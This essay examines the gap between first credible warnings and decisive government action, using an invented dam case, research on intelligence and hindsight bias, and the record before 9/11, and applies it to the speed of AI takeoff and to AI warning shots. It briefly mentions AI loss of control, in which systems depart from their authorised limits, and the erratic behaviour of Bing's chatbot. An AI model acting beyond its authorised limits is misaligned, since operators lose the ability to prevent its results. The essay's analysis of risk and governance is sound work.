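# The delay between first credible warning and fast government action in past crises

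## The claim and what it would take to test it

In September 2008 the United States government rescued failing financial firms within days, and in March 2020 governments across much of the world closed schools, businesses and borders about as quickly. Officials had had warnings about the new coronavirus for weeks and about the American housing market for years. Scholars of diplomacy and intelligence have studied this gap between warning and action for decades. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examines it in conflicts that diplomats might have prevented. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes it as a tendency among policymakers to discount early warnings and not act on them.

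The gap between warning and action matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers expect AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, or even days. The claim is that fast emergency action usually follows a long period in which governments had warnings and did little, and that the speed of AI should be compared with that whole period, not just the fast action at the end. If so, the speed with which governments acted in 2008 and 2020, once nobody could deny the danger, is less reassuring than it can look. A government that does little about warnings for two years and then acts in two days could miss a dangerous stretch of AI development that lasts six months.

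### Two clocks and a deadline

Testing this claim requires defining three terms. A credible warning is a specific, sourced alarm that reached someone with power to act, judged by what people knew at the time. Decisive action is the first government measure large enough to change the course of the crisis. Meetings, statements and studies do not count. A trigger event is the visible harm or shock after which inaction is no longer politically possible.

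In an invented case, an engineer tells the minister responsible for dams on 1 March that a cracked spillway will fail during the snowmelt, which peaks around 10 June. The only remedy is to lower the reservoir, which takes 40 days. The minister asks for a second study. On 10 June the spillway fails and the water destroys the first village. On 12 June the minister orders everyone else out of the valley.

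| Interval | Starts | Ends | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning-to-action time | 1 March, the report reaches the minister | 12 June, the evacuation order | 103 days |
| Trigger-to-action time | 10 June, the spillway fails | 12 June, the evacuation order | 2 days |
| Time available | 1 March, the report reaches the minister | 1 May, the last day to start lowering the water | 61 days |

The last chance to prevent the flood passed on 1 May, forty days before the flood was visible. To prevent it, the government needed a warning-to-action time of at most 61 days. A reporter who starts counting on 10 June will accurately say that the government acted in two days, but that is the trigger-to-action time, which does not show whether it acted in time to prevent the flood. Even an order within the hour on 10 June would have come too late to save the first village.

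It would still have saved more people further down the valley, so the short clock matters somewhat. In most crises the harm happens in stages, so late action still limits it. This doesn't settle whether late action could limit the harm from a loss of control over AI, which is the source of much of the disagreement about AI.

A long delay is also not necessarily a failure. If the engineer had expected the spillway to last another year, a 103-day delay would have been acceptable and the second study would have been reasonable.

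Officials seldom know in advance the date by which they must act. Ikani borrows from the political scientist James Wirtz the idea that warnings become less useful after a critical point, because defences take time to mobilise. On the morning of 7 December 1941, the last messages about a Japanese attack may have reached Pearl Harbor after that point. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) describes a related model from the US military's warning handbook, in which the room for preventive decisions shrinks as a threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous, so officials who wait for certainty have less time to act.

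These intervals make the historical part of the claim testable. If it is true, the trigger-to-action time should be a small fraction of the warning-to-action time across crises (about 2% for the dam). Crises that struck without credible warning would count against it, and so would governments that acted before the trigger event. Deciding which cases to count is harder. A false alarm is a credible warning of a harm that would not have happened even without action, and a government that did not act on one was right to wait. Ikani notes that successful warnings tend to look like false alarms afterwards, because somebody averted the harm. A list of famous disasters leaves out both false alarms and successful warnings, so it cannot by itself support the word "usually" in the claim.

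### Five stages from alarm to measure

A warning has to get through five stages before it does any good:

1. Detection: someone notices the danger.
2. Transmission: the news reaches people who can act.
3. Belief: those people accept that the danger is real and serious.
4. Authorisation: someone with the legal power to order a measure orders it.
5. Execution: other people carry the order out.

Proctor reports that CIA analysts have described a "fragile chain of warning" that fails if any link breaks. The links break in different ways.

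Detection fails mostly because the signals of an upheaval are weak and analysts see them among many others that mean nothing. Transmission fails because a warning travels up through units and offices, many of which can stop it, and because rival agencies may each hold a piece of it. AI already has a gap at this stage. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that rules requiring companies to report AI incidents are starting to appear, but that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an incident should go beyond national authorities to international coordination.

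Someone then has to believe the warning. In *Surprise attack*, Betts (1982) concluded that intelligence services had generally given warning of the surprise attacks of the mid-twentieth century, but that political leaders had not believed it. Proctor quotes a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

Officials can believe a warning and still be slow to act, however. A former intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails* argues that no office is responsible for the step between an analyst's warning and a policymaker's decision. Fixed procedures can also slow authorisation, even when everyone is in a hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting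 on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They tentatively suggest that one reason for the delay was a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

Execution is the physical part, the 40 days of draining the reservoir.

The two clocks cover these stages unevenly. A warning counts as credible only once it reaches someone with power to act, so the warning-to-action time leaves out detection and the first transmission, which may have taken months or years. That clock stops at the order, so execution shows up mainly as an earlier deadline. The measured interval is largely belief and authorisation, along with the further transmission needed to persuade other officials. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Strategic surprise* (2026) attributes most strategic surprise to roughly this sort of delay, which it calls "integration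 lag", meaning that institutions put information together and decide more slowly than events move.

Whether a case counts as a success depends on where the measured delay ends. Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as a success because the Biden administration received and accepted an accurate forecast. The Cipher Brief piece treats the same warnings as analytically correct but part of a failure, because governments imposed the heaviest sanctions only after the troops had crossed the border. The two accounts agree on the events, but Ikani assesses the warning only up to the point where leaders take it seriously and consider what to do. A comparison with AI should measure the delay until governments act, since accepting a warning doesn't protect anyone unless it leads to action.

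### What an AI takeoff is

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years, though some writers draw the lines elsewhere. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. So one person can call a two-year takeoff slow while another calls it moderate.

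Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. At around 3% a year, a more familiar rate for the world economy, doubling takes over twenty years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be a very strange time to live through. The test is really about notice: in a slow takeoff governments see four years of extraordinary growth before the steepest part, and in a fast one they don't. (Notice of growth is not the same as notice of danger, of course. A government might simply enjoy the boom.)

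The word "slow" can also mislead because continuous progress can still be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI progress is continuous but alarmingly steep. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and no more than another year to reach significantly superhuman AI. Some past governments have taken longer than that to act on a warning.

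MacAskill and Moorhouse use a thought experiment to explain why a fast takeoff would leave institutions so little time. They imagine history since 1925 running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The faster pace matters only because people's thinking and talking, and many institutional timetables, do not speed up with technology. They suggest this is equivalent to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day.

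Faster technology shortens the time available to act but leaves the time between warning and action roughly unchanged. A government that takes a year to get from warning to action can act in time against a danger that allows three years. If the danger develops ten times faster, the government still needs a year but has only about sixteen weeks.

That arithmetic assumes the delay is fixed, but some of it surely isn't. The minister who ordered a second study in March might have skipped it if the snowmelt had been a week away. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that very capable AI advisers could help decision-makers significantly, though they expect the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck. So the part of the claim about AI depends on how much of the past delay would have disappeared under more urgency and how much was built in. To test it, one has to know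 how long each stage took, as well as the total delay.

The comparison entered the AI debate in 2020 with *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had given institutions the advantages people expect from a slow takeoff, such as past experience and warning signs, and that most had wasted them. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

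### Warning shots

Much of the hope that governments will act on AI in time depends on a warning shot, meaning an AI incident that shows a serious danger without itself being catastrophic. *When have warning shots led to international …*, an essay from the newsletter The Option Space, uses the term more broadly for any event that makes extreme future risks vivid to policymakers and the public, arguably even the release of ChatGPT. There is some precedent for this hope. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes how an early computer worm, which its creator did not intend to do harm, so alarmed the US Defense Department's research agency that it led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team.

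Anyone who counts on a warning shot is counting on the short clock, with the incident as the trigger event and a burst of fast action after it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists timeliness among its criteria for a warning shot that works, meaning that the incident must come while an effective preventive response is still possible. At the dam, a leak that flooded a road in April might have persuaded the minister to act in time, but the same leak on 20 May would have frightened people too late to help.

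There may also be no single moment to react to. In a *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology defines loss of control as AI systems departing from their authorised limits until a human operator can no longer prevent the results, and it expects that this would probably not happen overnight. People also have to interpret an incident before it counts as a warning. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who, in response to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Since nothing terrible happened that time, anyone so inclined can call it a minor bug and patch it. On this view, a warning shot gets stuck at the belief stage just as a written report does.

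*Warning shots* (2026), an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, rejects the assumption that governments need such an incident before they act. It argues that politicians could wait for disaster with most past dangers because their own lives were not clearly at stake, but that advanced AI could kill them along with everyone else. On this view, politicians who understood the danger would treat it as they treat a possible war with a rival power. The essay's best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments seem to have grasped before anyone had set one off. If the essay is right, financial crises and pandemics are the wrong cases for estimating the delay for AI. But politicians would first have to believe the warning, and Betts found that leaders facing invasion often failed to do so, even though they had every personal reason to listen.

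## How to date a warning and a response

Measuring how long a government took to act on a warning requires a date for the warning and a date for the action. Historians can usually establish when someone wrote a memo or signed an order. Deciding which memo and which order to count is harder, and the choice can change the measured delay from months to days.

### Choosing the start

The invented dam had a single warning, but real crises usually have several. Suppose instead that a geologist published a worried article about the spillway on 3 October, and that the dam authority's inspectors filed a report on the crack on 15 January. The engineer reached the minister on 1 March, as before. On 1 June the weather service forecast that the meltwater would hit the spillway at full force on 9 or 10 June. The response also had several steps. The minister closed a campsite below the dam on 10 May and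 ordered the evacuation on 12 June, and the last residents left on 15 June.

| Start of the count | Days to the first measure (10 May) | Days to the evacuation order (12 June) | Days to the end of the evacuation (15 June) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First expert alarm, 3 October | 219 | 252 | 255 |
| First official report, 15 January | 115 | 148 | 151 |
| First warning to reach the minister, 1 March | 70 | 103 | 106 |
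| First warning with a place and a date, 1 June | The measure came first | 11 | 14 |

The delay before the evacuation order was therefore either 252 days or 11 days, depending on which date is used for the warning. The two days between the spillway's failure and the order are less than 1% of the longer delay and 18% of the shorter one.

The delay from the first expert warning to government action measures how slowly a whole society reacts, including the time it takes for news to travel. But a thorough search after a disaster will find an expert who predicted it, and that expert may also have predicted disasters that never happened. The delay can also include time before officials had seen the warning, which shouldn't be counted as slowness on their part.

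The first official report is easier to date, but it may have gone to an office with no power to order anything. In the example, it took 45 days to get from the inspectors to the minister. Counting from the first warning to reach someone with authority fits the question of whether governments act on warnings, and it follows from the definition of a credible warning. But it shortens the measured delay when staff keep bad news from a leader, so it's worth recording the date of the official report as well.

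A warning that names a place and a date often comes very late, if at all. The forecast of 1 June came a month after the last day to start draining the reservoir, so even an immediate response could not have prevented the flood.

The date of the first warning of the attack on Pearl Harbor depends on how specific a warning has to be. Small Wars Journal classes the attack as a tactical surprise but not a strategic one, because the United States had long known of Japan's ambitions in the Pacific and had spent decades developing a war plan. The delay runs to decades if it is counted from that general awareness, but a start date is hard to find if the warning had to name Oahu and the morning of 7 December.

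How specific a warning must be depends on the response being considered. Small Wars Journal treats Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as a true strategic surprise, too quick for policymakers to prepare new programmes or alliances. Yet Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, counts it as a case with a good warning. Charles Allen, the US intelligence officer responsible for warning, took satellite images of the Iraqi build-up to the National Security Council on 26 July, a week before the invasion. Both descriptions can be right, since a week is long enough to issue a threat but not to build an alliance. A workable rule is to measure the delay from when a warning is specific enough for its recipient to choose a measure and early enough for that measure to help.

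### Choosing the end

A government can nearly always point to an early first measure. The campsite closure had real effects, but it would have done nothing to protect the villages. Decisive action is a better end point for measuring the delay, but identifying it requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Sometimes no single order was decisive because many small ones added up. In those cases, a report should give the dates of the first and last orders.

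Full execution is the date that matters to the people in the valley. One can use it as long as one compares it with the day of the harm, and compares the date of the order with the last day to start. If the minister had ordered the draining on 20 April, the order would have come 11 days before the last day to start, 1 May. The draining would have finished on 30 May, 11 days before the flood. Comparing the order with the flood would wrongly suggest 51 days to spare, and comparing the finished draining with 1 May would wrongly suggest that it came 29 days too late.

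The best way to report the result is as a central warning-to-action time, with a range calculated from the other defensible dates. For the dam, the central figure is 103 days and the range is 11 to 252. People who argue about dates are often arguing about blame, so the minister's critics will count from October and the minister's lawyer will count from June. A range shows which conclusions depend on that choice. At the dam, the burst of action was much shorter than the wait before it, whichever of the four start dates is used. But the start date does affect whether the government could have prevented the flood, because it couldn't have if the count starts in June.

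A wide enough range can fit any theory, so each end needs a dated document to support it, and the rule for choosing dates has to stay the same from case to case.

### Signals and noise

The start of the delay is harder to date than the end, mainly because a warning rarely looks like one when it arrives. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why a country that could read Japan's secret codes was so unprepared for the attack. Her explanation separated signals from noise. The signals included decoded Japanese cables and ship movements, while the noise was the mass of conflicting or mistaken information that reached officials in the same weeks and months (Los Angeles Times, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*). "There was as much noise as there were significant sounds," Wohlstetter wrote.

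A warning that comes from an absence of messages is harder to date than a cable, because no document records the day the silence became alarming. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) built a mathematical model of an analyst deciding when to raise an alarm and applied it to Pearl Harbor. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread.

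After a disaster, investigators look for signals that it was coming, so the files they assemble consist largely of such signals. To judge whether a warning stood out at the time, one needs to know what else the recipient received that week, including alarms about places where nothing happened. Few published chronologies of disasters include those alarms.

### How knowing the outcome moves the start

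The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found a way to measure part of this problem. In *Hindsight bias*, a later note on the work, he credits Wohlstetter's book as a strong influence. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

In the first, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had really happened, and this sentence was false for three of them.

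Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57%, and said the description alone implied that figure. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% among students who weren't told the outcome and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In all of them, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

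The ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point relevance scale, students who believed the British had won rated this fact at 5.8, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. In Wohlstetter's terms, believing the British had won made the fact seem more like a signal and less like noise.

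Fischhoff's other two experiments make it less plausible that the students were simply learning from the result. He allowed that they might be, since a Gurkha victory could reasonably teach a reader that mountain weather was worse for the British than it had sounded. In the second experiment, he asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. This last task is close to what a historian does in deciding when a commander in 1941 should have been alarmed.

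The size of the effect is unsettled. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists one success and two failures on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failed replication, by Pinto (2024), added a measure of depressive symptoms. Its result is reported in almost the same words as the Brazilian one, so the two may not be independent.

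These results vary too much to support a standard correction for hindsight in a chronology. The direction of the error is clearer. Someone who knows the outcome will tend to read early, ambiguous documents as warnings, which moves the start date back and makes the delay look longer. The earliest dates in a range therefore deserve the most suspicion. A warning should count only for what its text claimed when it was written, including any doubts its author expressed.

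Fischhoff was concerned about more than fairness to officials. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the danger of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". People who think the last disaster was predictable see little reason to change how they look for the next one.

### Whether warning failures can be eliminated

Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that better organisation could never fully solve the problem of noise, because evidence about an adversary is ambiguous and reforms fade after the crisis that prompted them. Many remedies also create new problems. Betts pointed out that a more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, which make people less responsive to it. He considered two popular proposals, worst-case analysis and appointed devil's advocates, to be either impractical for leaders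 with little time or mixed blessings.

In 1973, for example, the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely in May than in October, according to Betts. No attack came in May, and David Elazar, the chief of staff who had challenged the intelligence officers' reassurances, lost credibility. In October Elazar was right but could no longer persuade his colleagues.

Betts also repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and every year the researcher told them they were wrong. "I was only wrong twice," the researcher reputedly said. At one prediction a year, the researcher would have been right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

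Nearly thirty years later Betts still held this view. FAS's *In Print* (2007) reports his warning that ambitious reforms of American intelligence may do more damage than they repair. According to CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of the same book, policymakers should accept that occasional disasters will happen and that intelligence successes are hard to measure.

The main reply comes from the political scientist Erik Dahl, whose book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares intelligence failures with successes and rejects the idea that attacks succeed because warnings get lost in noise. In his account, intelligence succeeded when there was a precise warning about a particular attack and a decision maker willing to listen. A review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* by the retired colonel Jamie Sculerati describes its comparison of Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway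 six months later. In both cases analysts had relevant information and presented it. Admiral Nimitz accepted the warning before Midway, but the commanders before Pearl Harbor were not receptive to the idea of an attack by aircraft carriers.

Sculerati adds that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information if they trust the source, while law enforcement officials have to assemble a case for court and tend to set ambiguous reports aside. Dahl's cases don't examine this difference. An admiral might therefore be able to act on a warning that a prosecutor could not use.

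Wirtz doubts that precision explains why some warnings succeed and others fail. Finding precise signals before the successes doesn't show that they were missing before the failures, and most warnings mix accurate information with noise. Allen's warning about Kuwait was about as precise as warnings get, but it did not lead the first Bush administration to act pre-emptively.

Betts and Dahl disagree less than they seem to. Dahl gives good reason to think that governments can avoid some failures, and Betts claims only that they can't avoid all of them. Betts also doesn't excuse any particular leader, since he attributes most major failures of attack warning to leaders' psychology. But their disagreement still affects how to date a warning. If only precise warnings count, the first warning will be dated late and governments will look responsive, which is roughly what Dahl's theory predicts. A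 chronology that uses Dahl's standard therefore can't be independent evidence for his theory.

### Why most good warnings are false

Suppose a danger is real in 1% of the situations an agency watches. The agency's warning source raises the alarm in 90% of the real cases and 10% of the harmless ones. If the alarm goes off, how likely is the danger to be real?

Take 10,000 situations. The danger is real in 100 of them, and the source catches 90. The other 9,900 are harmless, and the source wrongly raises the alarm in 990. That makes 1,080 alarms, of which 90 are real:

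90 / (90 + 990) = 0.083, or about 8%

Eleven out of twelve alarms are false, even though the source detects nine out of ten real dangers. Harmless situations are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. If the danger were real 10% of the time, half of the same source's alarms would be correct.

An official who doubts an alarm like this isn't necessarily complacent, even though the alarm has raised the probability of danger eightfold. A second alarm from an equally good source would raise it to 45%, and a third to 88%, but only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Two agencies that read the same intercepted cable amount to little more than one source. It is therefore often sensible to ask for a second opinion and to check where it came from.

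The error rates of real warning sources are seldom known, and a danger that has never occurred has no base rate. The calculation still shows what an official would have to believe to treat an alarm as probably true.

### When to act on a probable false alarm

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the probability of the danger, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would avoid. Acting costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Acting is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*, which gives the cost-loss rule:

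act when *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose draining the reservoir costs $10 million in lost electricity and irrigation, and the flood it prevents would cost $500 million. The threshold is 10/500, or 2%, so the minister should drain the reservoir on an 8% warning. Over twelve such warnings, draining every time costs $120 million and on average prevents about one $500 million flood. The minister will also have drained the reservoir unnecessarily about eleven times, and will probably be criticized for it. If the flood would cost only $100 million, the threshold rises to 10%, and the minister should not drain the reservoir on an 8% warning.

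*L* covers only the loss the action prevents. If draining would prevent half the damage, *L* halves and the threshold doubles to 4%. Cheap measures have low thresholds, so the sensible response to a weak warning is often a small one. A night watch on the spillway that costs $100,000 and would save $50 million by getting people out has a threshold of 0.2%. It would have been worth paying for at the 1% base rate, before anyone raised an alarm.

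Blum and Paté-Cornell's model follows similar reasoning. It compares the harm from each type of alert, true or false, with the harm from a missed one, and it counts an alert that leaves too little time to respond as missed. They concluded that although each possible Japanese attack was fairly improbable in 1941, the stakes were high enough for such reasoning to have been useful to decision makers. Waiting for certainty is a much stricter standard, and it makes sense only when acting would do nearly as much harm as the disaster. Yet people do wait, as the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) excerpts. He said people can't rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late.

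The simple rule assumes that the minister must act now or never. In March the minister could also have paid for the second study. Suppose the study costs $1 million, is as accurate as the first warning, and makes errors that are independent of the first warning's. If it finds no danger, the probability of danger falls back to 1%, below the 2% threshold, and the minister can leave the reservoir alone.

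- Draining at once costs $10 million.
- Waiting for the study costs $6.8 million on average, provided that the result arrives by 1 May. That is $1 million for the study, $1.7 million for the one chance in six that it confirms the danger and the minister drains the reservoir, and $4.2 million for the risk that it wrongly gives the all-clear.
- Waiting for a study that arrives after 1 May costs about $43 million on average, because by then draining can no longer prevent the flood.

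The second study is the best choice available if its result arrives earlier but a very bad mistake if it arrives later, even though the warning, the probability and the stakes are the same in both cases.

These calculations get less reliable as the loss gets larger. If *L* is big enough, the threshold falls so low that almost any alarm passes it, including alarms from people who raise them constantly. A government can't act on all of them, and some of the actions they call for would be very expensive or dangerous. If a catastrophe could happen only once, the costs also can't average out over twelve warnings.

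A long delay is therefore an error only when the probability is above the threshold and further waiting can't produce an answer in time to use it. On these numbers, the minister who ordered a second study in March did nothing wrong if the result was due in April. The mistake was to let 1 May pass with the reservoir still full and no result that justified leaving it that way.

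## The warnings before September 11, 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al Qaeda hijackers seized four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Osama bin Laden led the terrorist network from Afghanistan, where the Taliban sheltered him. Al Qaeda had bombed two US embassies in East Africa in August 1998 and the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in October 2000.

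Few failures of warning are as well documented as the one before September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission (2004), a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats, reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed over 1,200 people, including nearly every senior official concerned. Some new information has come to light since then, as the commission said it would.

### Warnings from 1998

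On 4 December 1998 the President's Daily Brief, the CIA's morning report, warned President Clinton of a possible hijacking. FAS's *Bin Ladin Preparing to Hijack US Aircraft and Other Attacks* reproduces the text. The raw report behind it, CIA's *Planning by Usama Bin Ladin to Hijack U.S. Airplane* (1998), was more precise than almost any later warning. According to that report, two members of the hijacking team had evaded security checks in a trial run at a New York airport, and bin Laden hoped to act before Ramadan began, around 20 December. The aim was to free Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", and other prisoners held in the United States.

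No such hijacking took place, and the report counts as a warning only of the hostage-taking it described. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking in August 1999 but judged it unlikely because it would give al Qaeda no chance to negotiate for Rahman's release. The report, the most specific warning on file, may therefore have made the real attack seem less likely.

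In September 2026 the CIA declassified 71 items from the President's Daily Brief, which moved the earliest known warnings to an earlier date. CIA's *71 Declassified 9/11 related President's Daily Brief products* lists one from 3 July 1998 titled "Reports That Bin Ladin is Planning Attacks Inside the US". Kinnard (2026), in *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida*, quotes another from September 1998, which warned that al Qaeda might fly an aircraft packed with explosives into an American city. The 9/11 Commission had already described that report, which came from a man who walked into a US consulate in East Asia and which nobody could corroborate. The new release shows that it reached the President's Daily Brief.

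These documents date the early warnings further back, which lengthens the delay, but they do not show that those warnings were much more usable. In its statement on the release, the CIA called its information at the time "sparse, vague, and imperfect". That description serves the agency's interests, but it also fits the documents. The record is still incomplete. In February 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board's *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) noted that the Commission's summary of the daily briefs remained classified.

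### 222 days to a meeting

Richard Clarke coordinated counterterrorism at the National Security Council under Clinton and George W. Bush. On 25 January 2001, five days after Bush took office, Clarke wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser, that "we urgently need" a review of al Qaeda by the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group for national security. Clarke wanted the principals to decide whether al Qaeda was a first-order threat. He also asked for decisions on covert aid to Uzbekistan and to the Northern Alliance, the main Afghan force fighting the Taliban, and on a response to the *Cole* bombing.

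The principals first met on al Qaeda on 4 September, 222 days after Clarke's memo. In the meantime, they had met often on Russia, the Persian Gulf and the Middle East peace process. The 9/11 Commission found that Rice did not answer the memo directly. In testimony reproduced by American Rhetoric, Clarke recalled being told that the matter should go to the Deputies Committee, one level below the cabinet.

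The deputies met informally on 7 March, before the Senate had confirmed all of them. On 30 April the CIA told them that al Qaeda was the most dangerous group the country faced, and they ordered a review of policy on Pakistan and Afghanistan. Stephen Hadley, Rice's deputy, circulated a draft presidential directive on 7 June. The principals approved it on 4 September with little discussion.

Rice and her colleagues thought they could not settle a policy on al Qaeda without one on Afghanistan and Pakistan. Clarke replied that the principals had met on Iraq and Sudan without a policy review. Both positions are defensible, but only Clarke treated time as scarce. The fight over the 2000 election had also halved the new administration's transition, which delayed appointments. Hadley told the Commission that they had moved the policy "as fast as we could move it along", but Richard Armitage, the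 deputy secretary of state, said, "We weren't going fast enough."

Clarke considered the draft directive essentially the same as a plan his office had written in December 2000, while Rice saw it as a comprehensive new strategy. The directive's stated goal was to eliminate al Qaeda as a threat, whereas Clarke's paper had aimed only to reduce the network to a "rump group" over three to five years. The administration had meanwhile asked Congress for a 27% increase in the CIA's counterterrorism funding, but it still spent most of the 222 days deciding whether and how to adopt proposals that were largely ready in January.

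The government took 222 days to decide, but a faster decision would probably not have prevented the attacks. Rice told Bush that the strategy would take about three years to work. To succeed by September 2001, it would have had to begin around September 1998, just after the embassy bombings. Clarke conceded to the 9/11 Commission that his advice would not have stopped the attacks even if the government had acted on it at once.

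### The summer of 2001

By spring 2001, reports of planned attacks had reached their highest level since the millennium alert in December 1999. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* follows these reports almost day by day. On 16 May officials learned that an anonymous caller to a US embassy had warned of an attack with explosives inside the United States. Clarke's interagency group put the warning at the top of its agenda the next day, but nobody could corroborate it. On 25 June Clarke told Rice and Hadley of six separate intelligence reports in which al Qaeda members spoke of a coming attack. On 28 June he wrote to Rice that the activity "had reached a crescendo" and that a major attack was likely in July.

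July passed without an attack. Reports from the middle of the month suggested that bin Laden had delayed his plans, perhaps by up to two months, and on 27 July Clarke told Rice and Hadley that the surge in threat reports had stopped. He urged them to stay ready because one report said an attack would still come. Some officials had doubted the reports all along. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered whether bin Laden was feeding them to the Americans to study their reactions. The Commission could not say for certain that the summer's reports were connected to the September plot, but it found that most of the intelligence community considered their number and severity unprecedented.

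The government acted quickly on this information overseas. On 21 June the military raised protection for American troops in six countries to the highest level. The Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, the Marines halted an exercise in Jordan, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. The United States and its partners started operations, involving 20 countries, against al Qaeda cells. These operations may have averted attacks on two or three embassies. In late July Italy closed the airspace over Genoa and placed anti-aircraft batteries at the airport for a summit that Bush attended.

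The domestic response consisted mostly of messages and meetings. On 2 July the FBI told federal, state and local agencies that it had no information about a credible threat of attack in the United States, although it could not rule one out. It asked them to be vigilant but suggested no specific measures. On 5 July the CIA briefed officials from the FBI, the FAA, the immigration service, Customs, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service. Attendees understood that they could tell their superiors but not send warnings to their field offices. A National Security Council official remembered telling them to "do what you can" within the secrecy rules. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary to share with the field but never received one.

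On 19 July Thomas Pickard, the acting FBI director, asked the heads of the field offices to keep evidence teams ready to investigate an attack, but he did not ask anyone to look for a plot. The FAA had the power to order new security procedures, but none of the few directives it issued that summer tightened security at airport checkpoints or on board planes. It also gave airlines and airports a CD-ROM that mentioned suicide hijackings, but added that "fortunately" it had no sign that any group was thinking of them.

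The 9/11 Commission gives several reasons for this contrast. Most of the available details concerned targets overseas, so officials presumed that a report naming no place meant somewhere abroad. Responsibility was also divided between foreign intelligence agencies, which watched for attacks on Americans abroad, and domestic agencies, which waited for evidence of terrorists already settled in the country. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the United States to attack it. Hadley said that he and Rice had not thought it their job to coordinate domestic agencies. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, assumed that the FBI was doing what it needed to do.

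The domestic agencies also didn't know what to do. Agencies working overseas had experience of such threats and what Clarke's deputy called a "playbook", so they needed no instructions. The domestic agencies had no plan, and nobody told them to write one. This seems the most important reason, because it explains why the government acted on vague warnings overseas but not at home. The comparison is imperfect, since many of the overseas reports named a country or region. But they rarely gave a date or method either, and the military still raised its protection level in six countries.

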